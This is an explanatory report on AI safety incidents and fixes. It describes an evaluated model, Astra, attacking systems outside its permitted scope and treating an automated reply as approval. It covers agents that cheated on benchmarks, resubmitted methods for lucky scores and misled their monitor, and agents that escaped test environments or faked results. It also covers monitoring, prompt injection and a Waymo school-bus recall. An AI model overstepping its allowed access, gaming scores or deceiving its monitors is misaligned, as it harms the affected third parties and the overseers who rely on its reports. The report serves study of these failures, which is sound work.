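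These figures reflect both willingness and skill. A weaker model's failed attacks would not count, so some of the increase may come from Astra's greater ability. Astra also often asked for permission, which the other two never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The reply was ambiguous, but Astra still occasionally attacked other systems after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

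AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates describe the model and not the product customers use. Astra may also have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. AISI says only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

Like OpenAI, AISI used earlier incidents to design its tests, and it believes the method could be expanded a great deal. It also says that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an urgent, unsolved problem.

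### How much outsiders could check

The report by Wijk and colleagues is the best independent evidence about the Hugging Face attack. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They confirmed much of OpenAI's diagnosis of the attack, but their work did not cover its plans for preventing another.

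A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash, guaranteed by law if necessary. METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results. It says outsiders need to be able to run the models and analyse the training data to find the causes.

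OpenAI agreed to some of this on 16 November, when it signed up four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether strong tests can make them do so, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. These questions cover much of branches A and C of the tree.

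OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

### Learning from incidents, or causing them

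David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in the autumn. He objects to relying on iterative deployment, in which a developer releases a system and strengthens its safeguards as problems appear. He argues in an essay for The Atlantic that AI companies should run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error (reported in People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

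Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism correct, according to thezvi. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, regrets helping to popularise iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing systems with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that if building much larger models has now become too dangerous, people will have found this out through iterative deployment.

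The long-running model is a fairly good example of what roon defends, because OpenAI limited its use, watched it and withdrew it when it misbehaved. The attack on Hugging Face is much harder to justify this way, since Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in an experiment. Robinson's proposal would not remove the need to learn from incidents, because he thinks alignment is an unsolved scientific problem, and engineers from other industries cannot supply a method that does not exist yet.

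### A proposed limit for the whole industry

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that common rules would let a company be cautious without falling behind.

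OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure means better predictions. It is a convenient measure of general progress if everyone uses the same text, but two models with equal perplexity could differ widely in how often they lie about their work or ignore their instructions. Developers could therefore use it to decide when to stop and check a model, but the check itself would still need tests for particular failures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

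## Ten alignment failures: an experiment in fixing each one

OpenAI made all its changes to the long-running model at once. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) took ten failures separately and measured a fix for each. They later revised the report and narrowed its title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

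AI agents did most of the research. Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, built the agents on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them search for ways to train each failure out of a small model. Earlier projects had tried something similar. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, agents studied how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of jailbreak. The newer experiment applies the same rules to all ten failures, which makes it easier to see whether different failures need different fixes.

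### How the agents worked

Four agents began by surveying published research on the failure. Five others then worked in parallel, each repeating the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so it cannot change its reasoning afterwards to suit them.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and approves or rejects it.
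4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result on a shared leaderboard.

The search on each failure lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions. They could not train the small model on benchmark data or on answers from Claude or any other stronger model. Without the ban on stronger models' answers, an agent could have copied Claude's good behaviour into the small model, and a high score would have been weak evidence that the method worked.

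### The ten failures

The last column gives the best method's score, from the August version by Chen and colleagues. The second-to-last column gives the larger model they later tried the fix on, and how many times larger it was.

| Failure | Behaviour to remove | Small model | Larger model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 26% |
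| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | Phi 14B (2×) | 39% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 8B (2.7×) | 40% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B | Phi 14B (4.7×) | 41% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | Phi 14B (3.7×) | 57% |
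| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | Phi 14B (2×) | 60% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | Phi-4-mini | Olmo 7B (1.8×) | 67% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 79% |
| Deception | Says something under pressure that it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma 9B (4.5×) | 82% |
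| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen 4B (2×) | 96% |

The small models have roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so an agent could retrain one in half an hour. For each failure, the team picked the usable model with the most room to improve. The percentages don't show which failures are hardest to fix, because the models and tests differ from row to row.

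The definitions are also narrower than the names. The one for sycophancy, for example, covers only part of what went wrong with GPT-4o.

### The score

The agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark *b*, the score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that the training closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

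Here $\text{baseline}_b$ is the untrained model's result, $\text{score}_b$ is the trained model's result, and 1 is a perfect result. A model that rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap, so its closed share is 0.5. One that falls from 0.6 to 0.5 has a closed share of −0.25.

Chen and colleagues combine the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. Suppose a method closes 0.5 of the gap on one benchmark and 0 on another. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 0.25, but the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0) = 0. A method that closed 0.25 of the gap on both would score 0.25 under either mean. An agent therefore scores zero overall if any benchmark ends at or below its starting point, even if its fix works on the others.

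This rule partly explains the low score for sycophancy. The best method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, so its overall score of 26% implies it closed less than 10% on the third.

### New tests, longer conversations and larger models

An agent that tries more than 100 methods against the same benchmarks may find one that works on those benchmarks and little else. For each failure, Chen and colleagues therefore withheld one benchmark from the agents. This benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the others, but with different material. For prompt injection, the held-out benchmark had the model use tools, unlike the other benchmarks.

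They insisted on the same mechanism because one name can cover several failure modes. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both deception, but a fix for one may not help with the other. The 82% for deception therefore covers only lying under pressure.

The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The improvement persisted when the team applied its chosen methods to the larger models, though these had at most 14 billion parameters.

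The team also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, while another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The team ran conversations of one, three and five turns, and the trained models did better for almost every combination of failure and length. This is the cleanest of the three checks because the team had not used Petri to choose anything, whereas it had used the held-out scores to choose which methods to test further.

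For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited several methods from different parts of the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations:

| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winning prompt-injection method closed 86% of the gap to the best possible rating of 1, slightly more than its 79% on the benchmarks. The deception method closed only 28%, compared with 82% on the benchmarks. The scales are not equivalent, but this suggests that the deception method worked much less well in unfamiliar conversations. The table also shows that a training method with a barely positive benchmark score can be worse than no training.

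### What the fixes cost

A model that refuses everything or writes nonsense may look safe, so the team also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if its model did clearly worse on any of these tests.

Because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, a method usually passed unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but all ten scores would fall only once in 1,024 times if training had no effect and the results were independent. The winning method for reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics.

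The revised report's claim that the fixes "largely" preserved general capability is more accurate than the claim in Anthropic's summary that they worked "without degrading capabilities". The loss of instruction-following is plausible because several of these failures involve following the wrong text. An agent working on deception warned in its paper that a model taught to ignore pressure might also learn to ignore legitimate instructions.

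### Safety scores that track general ability

The capability tests also help answer an older criticism of safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared benchmark results across dozens of models and found that many safety scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress in safety without doing any safety work. The paper calls this "safetywashing" and recommends that safety research pursue goals that can be separated from general capability.

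A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. A hospital is better off with a chatbot that makes fewer unit errors, even if the only reason is that the chatbot is more capable. But the developer can't use the lower error rate as evidence that a particular safeguard works.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after half an hour of training. General knowledge stayed level or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and instruction-following got worse, so greater capability is unlikely to explain such large safety gains. This does not refute the 2024 finding, which was about differences between models. MASK, a 2025 honesty benchmark that the agents used to measure deception, addresses that finding more directly. According to a research proposal that Chen and colleagues reprint, the MASK study found that honesty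 does not improve with scale.

### Why one benchmark is not enough

In a separate run on prompt injection, the agents had only one benchmark to improve. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark. On a third, the gap widened by 11.9%, which means the method made the model slightly worse at resisting one type of injection.

The team repeated the test on jailbreaks with three groups of eight agents, each group working on a different benchmark. Every group improved results on its own benchmark, where the typical agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap, respectively. When the team tried each group's winner on the three benchmarks that group had not seen, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

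A method can easily improve a jailbreak score by making the model refuse more requests. On one benchmark, the methods that the team rejected because they made models refuse too many harmless requests had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the methods it accepted. One trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

A safeguard tuned to one test may therefore not work against the failure more generally. The tests OpenAI built from incidents with its long-running model carry the same risk. Several tests of the same failure, from different sources, give much better evidence. Even then, training only makes the failure less likely, whereas some agent designs prevent incoming text from determining the agent's actions.

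### Did each failure need its own method?

The agents settled on different techniques for different failures:

- For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.
- For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely.
- For jailbreaks, agents combined training on safe answers with changes to the part of the model's internal activity associated with refusing. They switched to preference optimisation partway through, when it began to score better.
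- For deception, the winning method trained the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. It also used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything.

This pattern seems to support tailored fixes, but it may reflect researchers' habits as much as what each failure requires, because the agents mostly started from published work on that failure. A direct test would train a model against one failure using the method that worked best for another. Chen and colleagues report no such test.

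The methods also overlapped a lot. Of all 1,601 proposals, 74% trained the model on its own output and 63% included a way to keep it close to its original behaviour. Training a model to answer the same way with and without pressure had already worked against sycophancy and jailbreaks before anyone in this experiment applied it to deception. A developer might therefore use one technique for several failures and change mainly the examples.

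The technique still matters, at least for sycophancy. When the agents could use any permitted data but only plain training on example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap. This rose to 18.7% when they could also train the model towards the answers of a frozen copy of itself. With no restriction on technique, they reached 26.4%, mostly by adjusting the copy's internal activity so that it gave the model less sycophantic answers to learn from. Each figure comes from a single run on one small model.

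### Fixing ten failures together

The strongest evidence for a general fix comes from two larger experiments, in which 12 agents spent a week improving one model on ten types of harm at once. These harms overlapped with the original ten failures but also included self-harm, harassment and child safety. The best acceptable training reduced the average Petri rating from 6.54 to 4.30 on a model with 72 billion parameters, and from 6.20 to 4.92 on one with 32 billion.

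The ten goals rarely conflicted. On the larger model, 141 of 227 attempts improved all ten. The main conflict was with helpfulness, because the highest-scoring attempts also made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On the smaller model, such refusals accounted for 69 of the 73 rejected attempts.

But the improvement was uneven. The best acceptable training of the smaller model closed 54% of the gap for sexual content but only 12% for misinformation and 9% for help with harmful activities. A developer worried mainly about misuse would gain little from that general fix. The team did not train the same model separately for each harm, so the experiment can't show whether ten tailored fixes would have done better.

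Chen and colleagues also tried joint training on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its normal alignment training. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the agents had tuned their work against the same kind of audit that produced the score. The audit also covered only ten failures, while a company's full training must address many more. The two models were nearly equal in general capability (156 and 158 on one index), so the result is little evidence of whether a weak model could fix a much stronger one.

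### Agents against human researchers

The team also asked 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety to propose training methods. Each had published on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

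The humans had a serious disadvantage because they never saw a result. An agent could repair a method that scored zero on one benchmark and try again, whereas a human's otherwise good idea with the same fault scored zero overall. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability tests and scored above zero.

The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky measurements. If 150 methods all truly closed 30% of the gap, and the measurements had random error with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, the highest score would still be about 43% on average.

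For deception, Anthropic compares an average of 85% for the best agent method from each of several runs with an average of 20% for all six human ideas, which makes the difference look especially large. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that the human proposal closed about 68% of the gap without any trial and error.

The comparison is more informative about cost. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not including the graphics processors. The team paid its researchers $150 an hour, so one idea that took a person eight hours cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the tests, let agents search for promising methods and then refine what the agents find. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference, though every agent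 read research that people had written.

### Cheating by the agents

After the runs, a monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. The team confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) and excluded them. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In ten, it wrote training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases involved more than one type of cheating.

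Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, so cheating probably had little effect on the main results. The true rate could still be higher than 2.4%. Opus 4.8 reviewed the flagged records of agents built on the same model, and an agent that cheated without writing about it would be harder to catch. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

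### Failures without a test

All ten failures had public benchmarks before the experiment began, so someone had already noticed each failure, described it and found a way to measure it, which is often the hardest part. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so agents like these would have had no score to improve. The word "well-characterized" in the revised title reflects this limit.

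Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that would turn a few records of a new failure into a realistic test. Failures that appear only after days of work would remain difficult, because an agent can try hundreds of fixes that take half an hour each but far fewer that take days to test. The team also did not check whether its fixes would survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a commercial model would normally receive.

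### Errors that nobody detects

Agents can at least see whether a benchmark score went up. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are more worried about research with no reliable score. The four of them work at AISI, and they argue that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if none of the agents meant any harm. The argument runs:

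1. Researchers cannot safely observe whether a very capable model would cause a disaster, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models.
2. Someone has to judge what those results imply about the real model. People are often wrong about such questions, and they tend to be wrong in the same direction.
3. Training on human approval teaches agents to produce work that reviewers accept. The errors that remain are mostly the ones reviewers miss.
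4. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Here, the error might come to light only after a developer has released a dangerous model.

Agents can also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Reviewers can draw the wrong conclusion from correct studies if they combine them badly. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If the studies are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1% (1/1,025). But if they all rely on one assumption, and the reviewer still thinks after seeing the results that there is a 10% chance the assumption is wrong and the studies are worthless, the probability should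 be about 5%, or about 50 times higher.

In August, Chen and colleagues replied that their experiment was comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. They later replaced this with a more modest claim about pre-specified evaluations. The change was justified, because people had chosen the benchmarks after inspecting about 25 examples and 25 answers from each. Claude models also proposed the fixes, monitored the agents and ran the Petri audits, so they could share blind spots.

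The experiment shows that some misleading results can be detected. The single-benchmark fixes looked excellent until the team tried them on other tests of the same failure. This partly answers Bowkis and colleagues, who offer an argument but do not measure how often errors escape review. They suggest one way to measure this, in which a red team would have agents hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team would use other agents to look for them.

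## Waymo and stopped school buses: a regulator tests one fix

Unlike the training fix that failed on an unfamiliar benchmark, a fix for a driverless car gets its hardest test on public roads, where a failure can put people at risk. In November 2025 Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, updated its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating whether the update had worked.

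Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, because a child may cross the road. The bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, and drivers must wait until it has finished.

### From a news report to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident. But NHTSA thought there had very likely been others, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

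The school district in Austin, Texas, had video of many illegal passes. On 20 November, its lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025), which said the company's cars had illegally passed the district's school buses 19 times since the school year began. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

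Four days later, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo kept driving at those times, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district was still asking it in January to stop.

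On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo 12 requests, published as *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the software version involved in each incident and Waymo's account of the failure modes. It also asked when a remote worker may tell a car to go past a stopped bus, and how many stopped buses each car had encountered. Waymo had until 20 January 2026 to reply, with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer.

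Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after updating all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Owners usually have to take recalled cars to a garage, but Waymo owned these vehicles and could update them itself. The filing still put the defect, the remedy and the completion date on record, so NHTSA could check later incidents against them.

### The cause Waymo found

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the failure to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way.

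As with the Mars lander and the sycophantic GPT-4o, two features that were reasonable separately did harm together, even though no part had broken. A test of whether the car could recognise a school bus would probably have missed the fault, because the car had recognised the bus and begun to yield to it.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. Engineers found the cause in October, and on 30 October a safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of the normal schedule. With the new software, the car no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over waiting while a school bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended. Waymo says it validated the fix before releasing it, but the recall report does not describe the tests.

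This explanation may not cover every incident. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations by then, so at least seven had another cause, led to no citation or were missing from Waymo's count.

### Violations after the fix

The district complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure it that the software was in place. These five are weak evidence against the fix because the cars involved may still have had the old software. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, the last of the 19 was on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the update.

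By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations, five more than in its November letter. The holidays left only about five school weeks in between, so the rate was about one a week, down from an average of 1.5, but that drop could be due to chance. At the earlier rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in that time, and would have seen five or fewer about 24% of the time.

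The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a bus picking up students in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

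The November update was meant to stop a car from determining on its own that it was in the way. The update could have worked perfectly without preventing the January incident, in which the car stopped, its software was uncertain, and a person gave it the wrong answer. Passing a stopped school bus has at least two causes, just as a leak of tax records had three in the email agent's hazard analysis.

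A safeguard for the second cause would have to limit what the remote assistant can do. For example, when the car's cameras detect a stop arm, it could wait for a second person to agree with the assistant, or it could wait until the bus moves. NHTSA had already asked about the remote assistants' role 40 days before the incident.

The NTSB added another incident, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. It intends to issue safety recommendations, but Education Week (2026) notes that the agency cannot enforce them.

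### The recall query

NHTSA closed its first investigation in November 2026 and replaced it with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

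The statement that most incidents came after the fix shows that the update did not end the problem. Without the total number of incidents, though, it is little help in judging how well the fix worked. The fault was widespread for only about two months before the fix was complete, and the period after it was probably longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next six, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have halved.

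Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the months since March include the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation.

The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the query was still open on 20 November. At the start of December 2026, there was no public finding on whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents, and the NTSB had not yet named a probable cause.

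### What the crash statistics can show

When Waymo announced the recall, it also claimed to have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers gives a similar figure. They compared crashes per mile over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. They built the benchmark from police crash reports and estimates of miles driven, then adjusted it for unreported injuries and for the streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

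These differences are large, and the comparison is more careful than one with the national average. But the study is observational and was done by the company's own staff, and its data end in January 2025, seven months before the release that introduced the school-bus fault.

The fault would barely change even an up-to-date average. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over the miles that Waymo drives in a year, and Waymo's cars injure eight. If the fault injured one more child every two years, Waymo's yearly average would rise to 8.5, and the reduction in injuries compared with human drivers would fall from 92% to 91.5%.

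Waymo also reported that none of the incidents behind the recall led to a collision. This is weak evidence that the danger was low. If one illegal pass in 100 hit a child, there would still be a 79% chance of no collision in 24 passes (0.99²⁴).

By the same reasoning, the violations do not disprove Waymo's claim about crashes, because its cars could be much safer than human drivers overall but worse around school buses. When it announced the recall, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses too, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

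Human drivers set a low standard. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations during the school year, the vast majority by people. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as the Waymo. But people drive far more cars in Austin than Waymo does, so the totals don't show which is worse. A fair comparison requires the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for this reason, but the recall report doesn't include it.

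### How many clean encounters are enough?

Suppose the cars now meet *n* stopped buses and wait for every one. If each encounter has the same small probability *p* of a violation, and the encounters are independent, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

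So 3,000 encounters without a failure support the claim that the cars fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. The hospital's test of 3,000 swapped answers used the same arithmetic.

Whether one in 1,000 is good enough depends on how many buses the cars meet. A city fleet that meets 200 stopped buses each school day would reach 3,000 clean encounters in three weeks, but a failure rate of one in 1,000 would still mean a violation every five school days. Showing that violations happen less than once in a 180-day school year, or 36,000 encounters, would take 108,000 clean encounters, or three school years. A single violation in that time would raise the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

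The formula's assumptions are also generous. Encounters are not independent if the same cars meet the same bus at the same stop every morning, because a hundred encounters at an easy stop are little evidence of how the cars will behave at a hard one. And because *n* counts only encounters with the current software, in principle it returns to zero with every release that changes how the cars predict or respond to other road users. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, yet the August release introduced a fault that, by Waymo's account, had never appeared before.

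Waymo can add encounters faster in simulation or on a test track, but these are useful evidence only to the extent that they resemble real ones. A simulation that left out the remote assistants could not have revealed the January failure.

### Waymo's safety case and UL 4600

Road data alone cannot show that a rare failure is rare enough, so developers also have to make arguments about how the system works. In a 2023 paper, Waymo described its approach to safety cases, in which the top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into three layers: the design of the hardware and software, the car's behaviour on the road, and the running of the service. The fault in the August release belongs to the second layer, and the remote assistant's mistake belongs at least partly to the third.

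The paper explains the method but does not include the safety case for any particular release, so outsiders cannot see what Waymo claimed about school buses before August 2025, or whether it rechecked that claim when it changed the cars' predictions.

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. To follow the standard, a developer writes a safety case that considers the many hazards and common mistakes it lists, and gets an independent assessment. The standard sets no pass mark for driving. Developers also attach safety performance indicators to their claims, which are measurements taken once the vehicle is in use that would show if a claim is false.

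A branch for school buses might look like this:

- The car waits for a stopped school bus until the bus has finished.
  - The car recognises the bus and its signals. *Indicator: stopped buses that the car missed, found by reviewing recordings.*
  - The car does not drive on to clear the way. *Indicator: cars that moved while a stop arm was out.*
  - A remote assistant cannot wrongly send the car past the bus. *Indicator: answers that a second reviewer overturns.*
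  - A software update does not undo any of this. *Indicator: results of the same bus tests on every new release.*

Under this scheme, a single illegal pass is evidence against the safety case even if no one is hurt, and the developer has to find out which claim was false. The scheme is therefore much more sensitive than a crash rate. But it still depends on someone thinking of the third claim before a remote assistant gives the wrong answer.

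Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety engineer and the standard's lead author, judged in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it might not appear until early 2028.

### What Britain asks before a car may drive itself

The US federal government does not approve a driverless system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, most of which concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA acts if it finds a safety defect.

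Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to get government authorisation for its vehicle, which must be able to drive itself "safely" and "legally". The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. An illegal pass would therefore count against a car even if it had never crashed.

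The Act also requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver. Crash benchmarks like the one in Waymo's study include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so a car could beat the benchmark and still be less safe than a careful driver.

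The Act sets goals and leaves the tests to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. There is no record yet of how strictly officials will interpret "acceptably". British law does not require drivers to stop for school buses, so they would not be much of a test. A company that moved its cars from London to Austin would need new evidence that the cars stop for school buses.

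### Recall afterwards or approval beforehand

The best argument for relying on recalls is that a software update introduced the school-bus fault. A regulator that had approved Waymo's cars in July 2025 would have approved software without the fault. Officials could have caught it only by examining the August release, and presumably they would have had to examine every other release too, including the fix. Waymo began installing the fix six days after deciding to make it, and a review could easily have taken longer. If the crash statistics are roughly right, delaying the whole service would also mean that human drivers injure more people.

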